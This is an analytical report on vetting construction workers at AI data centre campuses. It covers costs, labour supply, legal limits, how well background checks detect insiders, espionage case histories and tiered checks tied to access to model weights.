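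Vetting could cost much more if it delayed the opening. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day. The daily figure rises to about $36 million if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $19 million if they last seven. Not all of this money would be lost in a delay, because an idle hall uses little electricity.

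Income-based estimates of the cost of delay depend on whose income is counted. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* annualised revenue of more than $20 billion on about 1.9 gigawatts of computing. That is roughly $29 million a day per gigawatt in revenue, not profit. A developer that leases out the building loses less. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, from the newsletter occamedge, puts the developer's revenue at risk at about $150 million per gigawatt for each month of delay, or $5 million a day. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites $14.2 million for a month's delay at a 60-megawatt site, equivalent to about $8 million a day per gigawatt.

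At Epoch AI's figure of $23 million per day of delay, the nuclear-style check with paid waiting costs as much as eight or nine days of delay, and the commercial check costs less than two. But a ten-day wait for one pipefitter does not delay the campus by ten days, because most waits overlap with one another and with other work. Waits become expensive when they hold up work on the critical path, such as commissioning the switchgear, which only a few technicians can do. If vetting those technicians delayed the opening by two weeks, the owner would lose about $326 million, more than the total cost of nuclear-style checks.

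A small vetting office would therefore be a false economy. A hundred extra staff at $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than half a day's delay would. North Highland's client expected to save more than $11 million a year by standardizing and shortening its training and badging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) values the savings from its entire package of looser rules at $45 million to $52 million a year across the nuclear industry, about what two days of delay might cost a single AI megasite.

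### How scarce are the workers?

Most published figures on the labour shortage come from organisations that would gain from being believed. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that construction needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Construction Dive notes that the 2026 figure is far below the group's estimates of 439,000 for 2025 and over half a million for each of the two years before. By the group's own estimates, the shortage was easing at the height of the data centre boom.

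The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5% over the past year, slightly more than the 34% that had increased it. Yet 42% reported project delays because they or their subcontractors lacked workers. Electricians were the hardest trade to find, and 81% of firms with openings for them struggled to fill them. Of the firms that reported on the effects of data centres, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 30% said they had increased turnover. Higher turnover would also mean more people to vet.

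Contractors have an interest in warning of a shortage, and the association ends its analysis by asking for public money for training and more lawful routes for foreign workers. Consultants have a commercial interest too. ThinkSet Magazine's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), published by the consulting firm BRG, warns of delays and legal disputes, but also reports that an average of about 481,000 American construction workers were unemployed in 2025. Both claims can be true, since an unemployed roofer in Ohio can't commission a substation in Texas.

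Fortune (2026) reports that the electricians' union, the IBEW, calls the need for new electricians a matter of "life or death" for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The magazine cites projections of more than 300,000 new electricians needed over a decade, while about 20,000 retire each year. The union gains members and bargaining power from the boom, which its president calls "a wave we are perfectly placed to ride" in IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*. The article also asks how one local branch will find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for five or perhaps ten years of work.

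The Bureau of Labor Statistics has less of a stake. It counts 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025 and projects growth of 9%, or 75,900 jobs, by 2035. It also projects about 72,700 openings a year, but openings don't necessarily mean a shortage, since many arise when workers retire or change occupations, and employers normally fill them.

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a model of the skilled trades from the think tank CSIS, estimates that AI construction will require between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, depending on how much is built. It assumes five worker-years of skilled labour per megawatt of data centre capacity, or 5,000 per gigawatt. Abilene had already used about 10,000 worker-years by June 2026, so the model's assumption may well be too low, even allowing for unskilled work and any capacity there above a gigawatt.

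A campus that needs 2,000 electricians needs about one in 400 of the country's total. There are enough nationally, but it is hard to persuade them to move to a small town in Louisiana, and a long or intrusive vetting process gives them one more reason to refuse.

### How many people each rule would exclude

Firms may already be losing workers to screening. In the contractors' survey, 36% of firms said jobs were hard to fill because candidates lacked a required credential, such as a driver's licence, work permit or clean background check, and 30% cited failed drug tests. These figures are shares of firms, so they don't show how many people failed.

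The table applies broader rates to the example campus's 36,000 workers.

| Rule | Share excluded | People |
|---|---|---|
| No felony conviction, ever | about 8% | 2,900 |
| Pass a urine test, including marijuana | 5.0% | 1,800 |
| Pass a hair test, including marijuana | 15.1% | 5,400 |
| US citizens only | 18–23% | 6,300–8,400 |
| Permission to work | up to about 13% | up to 4,700 |

The 8% is an estimate by the sociologist Sarah Shannon and colleagues for all American adults in 2010. Construction workers are mostly men, who have more convictions than women, so their share may be higher. A rule that covered only recent and relevant offences would exclude far fewer people, but no good figure seems to exist for the building trades.

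Drug test results depend on the test and on who takes it. The *Drug Testing Index* (2026), from the large testing laboratory Quest Diagnostics, reports that 4.3% of its US workforce urine tests were positive in 2025. The rate was 5.0% in pre-employment tests for ordinary jobs, but 2.2% across all tests in jobs where federal rules require testing. Hair tests, which can detect drug use over roughly three months, were positive in 15.1% of pre-employment cases. An owner that switched from urine to hair tests could therefore reject three times as many applicants from the same pool.

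Marijuana accounts for much of the total. In ordinary jobs, 4.4% of urine tests for it were positive, compared with 1.8% for amphetamines and 0.23% for cocaine. The marijuana rate was 5.7% in states that allow recreational use and 3.4% in states that allow neither recreational nor medical use.

ACHR News' *Data Center Demand, Immigration Crackdowns, and AI Shape a Mixed Outlook* reports that 35% of construction craft workers in 2024 were born abroad, according to an analysis by the Associated General Contractors' chief economist. In Texas and several other states, the share was half or more. Many foreign-born workers have since become citizens, but the table's citizenship estimate assumes that between half and two-thirds have not. Under the same assumption, a citizenship requirement would exclude 9,000 to 12,000 people in Texas, although electricians are less often immigrants than roofers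 or drywall installers.

The last row is the least certain. Pew Research Center estimates from the past decade put unauthorised immigrants at about 13% of construction workers, but a large campus that checks work papers probably has a smaller share. The law already bars employers from knowingly hiring unauthorised immigrants, so better vetting would only enforce an existing rule, but the effect on the workforce could still be large. In the contractors' survey, 12% of firms said workers had left or failed to appear because of actual or rumoured immigration enforcement.

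The rows overlap, so they cannot be added. Every unauthorised worker is also a non-citizen, and some people with convictions would fail the drug test. If the felony rule excludes 8% and the urine test 5%, the two together exclude from 8% to 13%. People who expect to fail may also never apply, so a site could lose them without recording any rejections.

The number of candidates a contractor needs is the number of jobs divided by the share of candidates who pass vetting. Filling 2,000 electricians' jobs takes about 2,220 candidates if 10% fail and about 2,860 if 30% fail. Finding 220 extra candidates is an inconvenience, but finding 860 could be very hard in a town where other campuses are hiring too, and those who passed could demand higher pay.

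### What the law allows an employer to reject

The Fair Credit Reporting Act slows down rejections, though it doesn't specify which convictions matter. The employer must give the worker a copy of the report, then wait a reasonable time before making a final decision. Lawyers commonly advise five business days. If the worker disputes an entry, the screening company normally has 30 days to investigate. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so one defective consent form used for all 36,000 workers could cost up to $36 million.

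The law's seven-year limit on reporting old arrests stops applying to jobs that pay $75,000 or more. The median electrician earned $63,190 in 2025, but CSIS puts the pay of electricians with data centre experience at $80,000 to $120,000. A screening company can therefore report a 15-year-old arrest that never led to a conviction for these higher-paid jobs, where owners are likely to be most cautious.

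Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, also restricts rules that don't mention race but exclude one racial group much more than another. Shannon and colleagues estimated that a third of Black men had a felony conviction, so a ban on everyone with a felony is such a rule. An employer has to show that the ban is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, has advised employers since 2012 to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves.

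Federal enforcement of this part of the law has largely stopped. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and later that year the EEOC moved to close its pending ones. The statute did not change, and workers can still sue. The statute also has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but an AI company's own policy would not qualify.

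State hiring laws differ widely. California bars most employers from asking about convictions until they have offered the job, and then requires them to assess each person individually. Louisiana, where Meta is building, bars employers from considering arrests that did not lead to conviction and requires them to weigh a conviction against the duties of the job. Texas has no equivalent statewide law for private employers. Some states also protect people who use cannabis outside work. California is one of them, but its cannabis law exempts the building and construction trades, so an employer there could reject an electrician for a test result that it would have to overlook in an office worker.

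Export control rules generally don't let an owner avoid the ban on citizenship discrimination, because they treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens. The ban doesn't protect people on temporary visas, though rejecting them because of their national origin can still be unlawful. Employers also can't demand extra documents for Form I-9 from people who look or sound foreign. An owner that wants stronger proof of identity is safest asking everyone for the same proof at the badge office.

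### What a union can contest

Under many collective agreements, a union member who loses a job can also file a grievance, and an independent arbitrator may decide whether the employer had just cause. Employers generally have to bargain with the union before drug-testing current employees, but not before testing applicants. This distinction is awkward in construction, where the same electrician may be an applicant several times a year.

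A grievance is also directed at the employer, but the owner decides who enters the site. If the owner cancels a badge, an arbitrator may award back pay from the subcontractor but can't readily order the owner to let the worker in. At nuclear plants, the licensee often employs the workers itself, and in 2012 a federal appeals court sided with an IBEW branch that wanted arbitrators to review the company's refusals of access. For a data centre, the campus-wide labour agreement would be the natural place to set the grounds for rejection, the time allowed for an appeal and who hears it.

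No national building union appears to have taken a public position on security vetting at AI megasites. Levy reports that union leaders have allied themselves with the technology companies and repeat the argument that the country is in a security race with China. That would make it hard for them to oppose all vetting. A Pennsylvania state senator complained to Levy that unions would not support anything that might impede data centres. But unions also have to represent the members whom a strict rule would shut out. At the IBEW's Washington-area branch, data centres provide at least half of all working hours. If every data-centre owner there barred people with old convictions, members with such convictions would lose access to at least half of the branch's work.

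### For and against strict exclusion

Supporters of strict exclusion can argue that one successful theft of model weights or act of sabotage could cost more than vetting everyone, and that an electrician rejected by a campus can still work on other projects, such as hospitals. Fixed rules are also quick to apply and hard to get around, even for a staffing agency with a financial reason to try. There is also a safety argument for drug tests. In Quest's figures for ordinary employees, 0.61% of urine tests after accidents were positive for cocaine, compared with 0.19% of tests before employment. The difference is a reason for caution around live equipment, though it doesn't prove that cocaine caused the accidents.

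A lifetime ban on workers with criminal convictions would treat someone convicted of burglary at 20, who may now be a 45-year-old master electrician with two decades of steady work, the same as someone released last month. However well an old record predicts harm, fairness requires at least a chance to explain it. Broad bans also hurt the site by removing experienced people. ThinkSet Magazine warns that safety risks rise when contractors assemble large, less experienced crews in a hurry. Such bans also give workers with records a strong reason to lie on the form, because they know any admission means rejection.

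The cost of reviewing criminal records individually is too low to justify a blanket ban. If the owner spent four hours on each of the 2,900 people who might have a felony conviction, it would pay about $580,000, less than the cost of an hour's delay. Fixed exclusions make sense for a short list of recent, serious offences and for the few jobs with access to model weights or live controls. For other jobs, such as laying bricks or installing cables in an empty hall, the owner can afford to review each person's record.

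## How much would vetting catch?

Suppose that 4 of the example campus's 36,000 workers mean to do serious harm, and that a background check flags half of them and 5% of everyone else. The check would flag about 1,800 harmless people and 2 dangerous ones. The other 2 dangerous workers would receive badges.

A flag is still informative. Without a check, any given worker has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being dangerous. A flag raises this to about 1 in 900, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 17,000. But ten times a tiny risk is still a small risk, so a manager who rejects everyone with a flag will nearly always be rejecting a harmless person. The general formula is:

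*P* = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

*P* is the chance that a flagged worker is dangerous, *b* is the share of all workers who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous workers the check flags, and *f* is the share of harmless workers it flags. The values of *b*, *s* and *f* in this example are guesses. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Dangerous workers flagged | Dangerous workers missed | Harmless workers flagged | Harmless workers per dangerous one flagged |
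|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Check flags 90% of dangerous workers | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Check wrongly flags 1% | 2 | 2 | 360 | 180 |
| Check wrongly flags 0.1% | 2 | 2 | 36 | 18 |
| 40 workers are dangerous | 20 | 20 | 1,800 | 90 |
| 360 workers are dangerous | 180 | 180 | 1,780 | 10 |

In every row, most of the flagged workers are harmless. For the check to flag equal numbers of harmless and dangerous workers in the original example, it could wrongly flag only 2 people in 36,000, and no search of court records is that precise. So most flags will be false alarms as long as dangerous workers are rare. The number of dangerous workers who get through is far less certain, because it depends on *s*, which nobody appears to have measured for the checks that construction sites use.

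A second check involves a trade-off. If everyone takes two independent checks of the same quality and the site rejects only people who fail both, it turns away about 90 harmless workers but catches only 1 of the 4 dangerous ones. If it rejects anyone who fails either check, it catches 3 but turns away about 3,500 harmless workers. Real checks are seldom independent. For example, two searches of the same court records will miss the same people.

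Four may also be far too many if the worry is spies. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, estimated that a foreign-born person in the United States has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance each year of committing an espionage-related crime and being caught. The example campus uses about 27,000 years of labour. Even if all its workers were foreign-born, that rate would mean one caught spy for roughly every 80 such campuses. The true rate among campus workers is probably higher, because some spies are never caught and most residents have no access to anything a foreign government wants. The government was the victim in 83.3% of the cases and firms in 16.3%, but that split may be a poor guide now that companies own some of the most valuable secrets.

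Researchers have trouble improving on such guesses because they have so few cases. PERSEREC, the US defence department's research centre for personnel security, once had too few spies to study, so it studied police officers who had committed serious crimes instead. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) lists scarce data among the main obstacles to detecting insiders at nuclear sites, along with signs that are subtle and change as people adapt.

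### Four different adversaries

The calculation treats the 4 dangerous workers as interchangeable, but a check that finds one may be useless against another. Suppose they are a thief, an angry or impaired worker, a worker recruited by an outsider after being hired, and a foreign state's agent with a clean record. A check that flags 2 of the 4 will probably flag the first two and miss the recruited worker and the agent, who are the most likely to want the model weights.

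| Adversary | What could help before hiring | What could help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Proof of identity, criminal records, former employers | Alerts about new arrests |
| Angry or impaired worker | Former employers, drug test | Observation by supervisors and colleagues, random drug tests |
| Worker recruited after hiring | Very little | Alerts about debts and arrests, reports of suspicious approaches |
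| Agent placed by a state | Strong proof of identity, government intelligence files | Computer logs, reports of unusual behaviour |

### Thieves and criminal records

The evidence that criminal records predict conduct at work is mixed. They should be most useful for screening out thieves, because a past theft is the same kind of act the owner fears.

The largest study covers the US armed forces, which admit some people with felony records after a "whole person" review. The sociologists Lundquist, Pager and Strader followed 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. According to UMass Amherst, Lundquist's university, the military discharged 6.6% of those with felony records for legal offences, compared with 5% of the others. Recruits with felony records were also 32% more likely to be promoted to sergeant than similar recruits without them.

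If the same rates held for the roughly 2,900 people on the example campus who might have a felony conviction, about 190 of them would commit an offence. If the site replaced all 2,900 with people who had no conviction, about 145 of the replacements would commit one. The site would have about 45 fewer offenders, but it would have turned away some 2,700 people who would not have offended. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the military had selected the most promising applicants with records and a contractor in a hurry might be less selective.

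Civilian results vary with the job. In American call centres, sales staff with criminal records were about 34% more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct than colleagues without records. Among customer service staff, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Sales staff with records also stayed longer, which saved employers about $746 per worker in turnover costs, while expected theft losses rose by only $43. Theft losses could easily exceed the savings in a hall full of AI chips. Griffith (2020) found that a criminal record did not predict the performance of 627 customer service workers at a telecommunications company, but workers who perform well can still steal. None of these studies covers construction workers.

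RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) warns that employers may exclude good workers if they don't know which factors in a background check predict reoffending. *Safe to Hire* (2026) uses data from seven states to build a statistical model of how likely a job candidate with a given record is to reoffend. The model outperforms some existing approaches, though problems of fairness and practical use remain. It also predicts reoffending in general rather than theft from an employer.

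### Anger and impairment

Conduct in earlier jobs may predict misconduct better than convictions do. Forensic Magazine's *Police Misconduct Often Traceable to Warning Signs before Hire* describes a study by Dilchert and colleagues that tracked 6,075 officers at more than 150 American law enforcement agencies for up to five years. Officers with an earlier reprimand, suspension or dismissal were more than six times as likely to be fired from the new job as officers with a clean disciplinary record. Temper problems, domestic violence, bad credit and frequent job changes were also strongly linked to misconduct.

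These results support the nuclear plants' practice of asking former employers why a worker left. An electrician's removal from an earlier site for breaking access rules probably predicts future trouble better than an old conviction does. Other warning signs from policing would work poorly at these sites. Frequent job changes, for example, are normal for travelling electricians, so a site that treated them as suspicious would flag much of its workforce. Even if an earlier dismissal also made serious sabotage six times as likely, which nobody has shown, the risk would rise only from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,500.

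Some people become dangerous after they have passed every check. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defence contractor, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, and the useful evidence about him appeared long after he was hired. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a PERSEREC study, notes that Alexis had passed repeated background investigations and had spoken to medical and security staff about mental health complaints within a month of the attack.

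How often anger comes first is unclear. Only 4.6% of roughly 1,100 cases in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) showed signs of it. But according to Herbig, researchers at the same university compared computer sabotage with espionage in 2006 and found that stressful events, including punishments at work, had contributed in most cases. Both findings could be right if anger matters more in sabotage than in other insider crimes, or if many case files don't record it. Impairment is easier to detect, because a drug test can reveal some of its causes.

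### People who turn after hiring

A check on a worker's first day cannot detect a plan the worker forms later. Herbig used court papers, press reports and other open sources to analyse 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. When they began, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not, and the status of the other 9 is unclear from the sources. About two-thirds had therefore passed a government investigation, which for most of them was deeper than any check a data centre can run.

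The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often clearances fail. People with clearances have access to the secrets, so they would dominate a list of spies even if the vetting were excellent. The list also leaves out everyone whom investigators turned away and the far larger number of cleared people who never betrayed anything. It does suggest that a good vetting result at hiring becomes less reliable over time. About half of those who began spying in 1990 or later were 40 or older, an age at which many people have held a job for years.

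Records often didn't show their reasons. Money was a motive for 28% of this later group, down from 45% of those who started in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second at 22%, followed by resentment and the wish to please somebody. About two-thirds received no payment. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at a military command in Hawaii, passed secrets to a much younger Chinese student with whom he was having an affair. He declared the student as a foreign contact, as required, but changed her name to a man's.

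Debt is the most common warning sign in the data. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 people, or 33%, in the six months before they began. But many honest people are in debt too. If 10% of all workers had similar debts, a worker in debt would be about three times as likely to be dangerous as the average worker, which would raise the chance from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2,700. That may justify talking to a technician who can reach the weights, but it is a poor reason to reject an electrician. The sources also date from after the arrests, when reporters and prosecutors were looking for explanations, and they include no comparison group of honest employees.

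Workers are often recruited by people they already trust, and vetting the worker does little to prevent this. In the later group, 39 people volunteered and 27 were recruited, 16 by foreign intelligence services and 11 by friends or relatives. In Carnegie Mellon University's data on all kinds of malicious insiders, outsiders recruited or induced 14.0% of the insiders, and 21.3% colluded with at least one outsider.

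People can also spy without a security clearance. Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to classified information. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed government documents, acted without one. After two months in the job, he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy. The firm had lied to government auditors about its procedures. Jeffries had lost a clerk's job at the FBI and spent several years in drug rehabilitation. A closer look at his background might have prevented the theft, but so would a rule keeping uncleared messengers away from classified papers.

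### Agents with clean records

A state that recruits an agent before they apply for a job can plan for the hiring check. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both then built careers in the US government. Montes became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years. Walter Kendall Myers also agreed to work for Cuba and then, on Cuban instructions, sought a job with access to secrets. He received a Top Secret clearance at the State Department and spied for three decades with his wife, who never had a clearance.

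An employer would have learned almost nothing about these people from criminal and credit records. The problem was their loyalties, which only intelligence work, a careless remark or a confession was likely to reveal. However, they were after government secrets, and no comparable case from a data centre is public. Placing an agent for years is expensive, so a state might prefer to recruit someone who already works on the site or to attack the computers from abroad.

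Other agents are easier to catch because they use false identities. In *Continuous Vetting and the Challenges of Expanded Access to Information*, a presentation for companies that handle radioactive materials, Crowe (2026) puts the number of remote IT workers that North Korea has placed in foreign companies at between 3,000 and 10,000. Its aims include wages, extortion and technology theft. The scheme works best when nobody meets the employee. Builders have to turn up in person, which makes impersonation harder, but data centres also have remote engineers, some of whom can control the cooling or the servers.

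### What an official review found

The best official test of a large worker-vetting scheme is an independent assessment of TWIC, the card for port workers. Congress ordered the assessment, and a research centre run by RAND visited 45 maritime sites and interviewed nearly 200 of their staff. The conclusions in the Department of Homeland Security's summary, *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020), closely fit the four adversaries. The card works best against known or suspected terrorists who need repeated access to a port, is weaker against someone who needs to get in only once, and would not detect an attacker with a "clean" history.

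The researchers could not estimate how much security the card provides. Instead, they calculated how often a rule requiring more ports to read the cards electronically would have to prevent an attack to justify its cost of $37.7 million a year. The rule would break even if it prevented one smaller attack every 54 years or one larger attack every 195 years. Those figures imply losses of about $2 billion and $7.4 billion per attack. The researchers doubted that the rule would break even, because attempted attacks on ports had been too rare.

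An AI company can do the same sum, but the answer depends almost entirely on the share of attacks that vetting would stop, which nobody knows. Suppose an insider attack would cost the company $10 billion, and nuclear-style checks of all 36,000 workers would cost $197 million, including paid waiting time. If the checks would stop half of such attacks, they pay for themselves when the chance of an attack during the build is at least 4%. If they would stop only one in ten, which seems more realistic against a foreign state, the chance has to be at least about 20%.

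GAO's more recent audit of the card doesn't show whether the card makes ports safer either. It counted failures to follow the rules, and how well a port follows them may not reflect how safe it is.

### Benefits that the arithmetic leaves out

Supporters of vetting can fairly object that the calculation counts only people who apply, while a thief who expects a fingerprint check may look for work elsewhere. This is plausible, and the low rate of failed drug tests in jobs where federal law requires testing is consistent with it, though those jobs may also attract different people. Spies may be harder to deter, since at least 58 of the 209 people in Herbig's study started by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched such buildings. The data don't include people who were deterred, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. It is probably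 greatest for opportunists and smallest for intelligence services.

The case for screening out false identities is much stronger. An identity check doesn't have to predict what anyone will do, only confirm who they are, and a careful one should raise few false alarms that a second document can't resolve. The North Korean workers and the nuclear plants that admitted people with fraudulent papers show that the problem is real. Researchers who assessed the port card judged fingerprints and other biometrics better than the alternatives for verifying identity. No one has yet measured how much theft or sabotage identity checks prevent.

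Vetting also leaves a record that helps after something has gone wrong. If inspectors find a hidden device in a ceiling, a reliable list of who worked in that room, and for whom, could reduce 36,000 possible suspects to a few dozen. A signed disclosure can help too, since a false answer such as Bishop's is evidence of concealment. This rests on individual cases and common sense. In the espionage data, investigators stopped 54 of the 209 people before they had passed anything on, often with an undercover agent posing as a foreign buyer. A company can't run that kind of operation itself, but good records would give the FBI somewhere to start.

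Continuous vetting is the most direct answer to people who become disloyal after they are hired, and it has at least one clear success. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph 16 months later, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances, and he was under arrest by November 1996. Most private employers are not allowed to use polygraphs, so a data centre would have to rely on alerts about arrests and debts, which would have missed Montes and the Myerses. Long spying careers have become less common. Of the spies who started in 1990 or later, 18% lasted five years or more, compared with 37% of those who started before 1980. Better monitoring may be one reason, but some of the longest-lasting recent spies may not have been caught yet.

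Alerts produce false alarms for the same reason that hiring checks do. There seems to be no public count of how many of the government's alerts have revealed a real threat. Crowe recommends focusing most on workers with the most access and knowledge, which at least reduces the number of alerts that someone has to read.

Behavioural observation relies on people noticing a change and then reporting it. The sources describe radically different behaviour before or during the offence for only 29 of the 209 spies, or 14%, though colleagues may have seen more than they told anyone. In an experiment described in MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more blatant than the last, and no more than 39% reported them. Those employees only had to report a stranger, and a pipefitter may well be more reluctant to report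 a friend of ten years.

Software could watch for some of what colleagues miss or don't report. Baweja and colleagues see advantages in AI systems that monitor a nuclear site around the clock and apply the same criteria to everyone. They also warn that such systems could invade privacy, disrupt work and give attackers a new target. There are so few real cases that it would be hard to test whether such a system could recognise an insider, and a person would still have to investigate each false alarm.

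## How could a site match its checks to the risk?

If deep checks mostly flag harmless people, a site may gain by running them on fewer workers. Someone who levels the ground for a car park cannot do the same harm as someone who replaces parts in a running server. A campus could therefore sort its workers by which places they can reach, at what stage of the build, and with what equipment. NPSA already tells data centre owners to base screening on the role. That is harder on a construction site, where an electrician's role changes as the building goes up.

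### Four groups

Suppose the example campus divides its 36,000 builders into three groups and puts its separate permanent staff of 1,000 in a fourth. The headcounts are assumptions, since no operator appears to publish such a breakdown.

| Group | People | Check before access | Escort rule | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor and shell crews | 17,000 | Strong proof of identity and a commercial check | None outdoors or in an empty shell; no entry to halls with servers | Commercial check every year |
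| Power and cooling trades | 16,000 | The same, plus calls to the past year's employers; a nuclear-style check for the 2,000 who work on live equipment or its controls | Escort in any hall with servers, except for the 2,000 | Commercial check every year; continuous vetting for the 2,000 |
| People who install or service servers | 3,000 | Nuclear-style check | Escort until the check is complete, then work in pairs | Continuous vetting; monthly review of who still needs access |
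| Permanent staff with access to live systems | 1,000 | Nuclear-style check, plus interviews for anyone who can reach the weights | None in the areas their job requires; escort elsewhere | Continuous vetting; monthly review of access; full new check every 18 months |

Until a law opens the FBI's files to data centres, the nuclear-style check would have to do without the fingerprint search.

Under this scheme, 6,000 of the 37,000 people, or 16%, would need the deep check. The vetting office would open about 8 deep investigations each working day instead of 49. If workers are paid while they wait, all the checks would cost about $67 million, compared with $203 million for giving everyone the nuclear-style check. If one person in ten fails the deep check, it would exclude 600 people instead of 3,700, though the commercial check would exclude about 1,550 others.

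These savings depend heavily on the figure of 2,000. If half of the power and cooling workers needed access to live equipment, the number of deep checks would double to 12,000. The owner can influence this number by giving commissioning and controls work to dedicated crews and starting their checks early, instead of letting each subcontractor send whoever is free that day.

Workers also move between groups. NPSA warns that some contractors stay for years on renewed contracts with little or no new screening, and that others move to a department that doesn't know which restrictions apply to them. The badge system should therefore treat a change of group like a new application. An electrician's badge for the empty shell should not open a hall with servers, even if the foreman says the electrician can go in.

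### Published proposals

The published proposals for AI sites also match checks to access, but they start with access to the AI models and pay less attention to the building trades. In their draft for the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where machines may hold or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The draft's five sensitivity levels depend on a person's access to the models and to critical infrastructure. An unfinished hall with no connection to the protected network would count as a Black Zone, so a site could use the four groups to set the rules for builders that the five levels lack.

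RAND researchers would reduce the number of people who need access. Their *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites that run finished models and protect them from the most capable states. Such a site has fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. It uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. RAND says operators could build one now with proven technology, but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions limit general use. A company that trains new models and changes its software every day could not run a whole megasite this way, though it might run one hall.

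Less demanding standards are also in preparation. The programme of NIST's July 2026 workshop included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3, the level at which insiders become a central concern. Another talk covered AI705, which adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. Neither document appears to be public. An SL3 standard could matter more than SL5 to most owners, because they could apply it to campuses already under construction.

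*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against nation-states. A phased approach would suit personnel checks well. An owner could verify every worker's identity and keep a reliable roster this year, while Congress or a state decides whether to allow searches of government files.

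### What could play the part of fuel loading?

At a reactor, the strictest rules start around the time workers load the first fuel, because a failure can then endanger the public. Danger on an AI campus grows more gradually, but full checks could start when the chips arrive, when the first hall gets power, or when model weights are first on site.

The arrival of the chips is the easiest stage to pinpoint, because someone signs for each delivery. It is also when theft becomes most tempting. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of hardware costs, a hall with a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus's machines would hold about $3 billion of hardware. Chips are worth stealing from the day they arrive, and someone could alter a server before it is switched on, whereas fresh reactor fuel poses little danger in storage.

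Halls often get power before their servers arrive, so that crews can test the systems with equipment that imitates the servers' load. At that stage, a mistake can kill someone, but sabotage would mostly cause delay. If full checks started when each hall got power, they would cover many electricians long before there was much to steal. That point is better suited to starting safety training and drug tests, and to vetting the few people who can control equipment that also serves a running hall.

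The model weights most resemble loaded fuel, because they are what a foreign state would probably want most. But they are a poor signal for when to start full checks. They can arrive over the network without a physical delivery or a signature, and a landlord may not know when a tenant loads a model. A training run also creates new weights on site, beginning with its first checkpoint. Full checks that started with the weights would miss most of the people who installed the servers, because they would have left by then.

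Under the SL5 definitions, a hall becomes a Red Zone when its machines gain a network path to protected information. Because somebody has to make that connection, it is a more visible marker for starting the strictest rules. An owner could require completed nuclear-style checks before the first chips enter a hall, then add two-person work and full access logs before connecting it. If checks take ten working days, contractors would have to submit names at least two weeks before the first chip delivery.

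### A start date for each hall

Each hall needs its own start date, because a campus fills its halls one after another. If the example campus opened its first hall after 12 months and its last after 36, it would be building and operating at the same time for two of its three years. A single date for the whole campus would come too late for the first hall or years too early for the last.

Separate dates work only if crews in the unfinished halls can't walk into the finished ones. US intelligence agencies have the same problem when they renovate a secure room in a building still in use. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) requires barriers that keep construction workers from reaching or seeing operations. A campus would need solid walls between finished and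 unfinished halls, separate entrances, and badges that work on only one side. Builders would also need their own tool stores, toilets and break rooms, so nobody has an everyday reason to cross.

Pipes and cables are harder to separate than people. *Open Questions*, a list of unresolved issues in the SL5 draft, includes the question of how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. It also leaves open whether the systems that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building. On a campus with a common cooling loop, a pipefitter working in an unfinished hall may be able to cut off water to a hall that is already running.

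An owner can lock the shared valves and switches and reserve work on them for the 2,000 deeply vetted tradespeople. Giving each hall its own plant would separate the halls more completely, but it would cost more and would have to be included in the first drawings. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

### When escorts cost more than vetting

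Escorts let a site use people it has not vetted, but each escort is a vetted worker who can do little else that day. There is no accepted ratio of escorts to workers. The rules at Vogtle set no maximum, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center leaves the number to the site's security manager, who decides case by case and records it in the security plan. One escort might reasonably watch ten people painting a single room, but someone working inside an open server probably needs their own escort.

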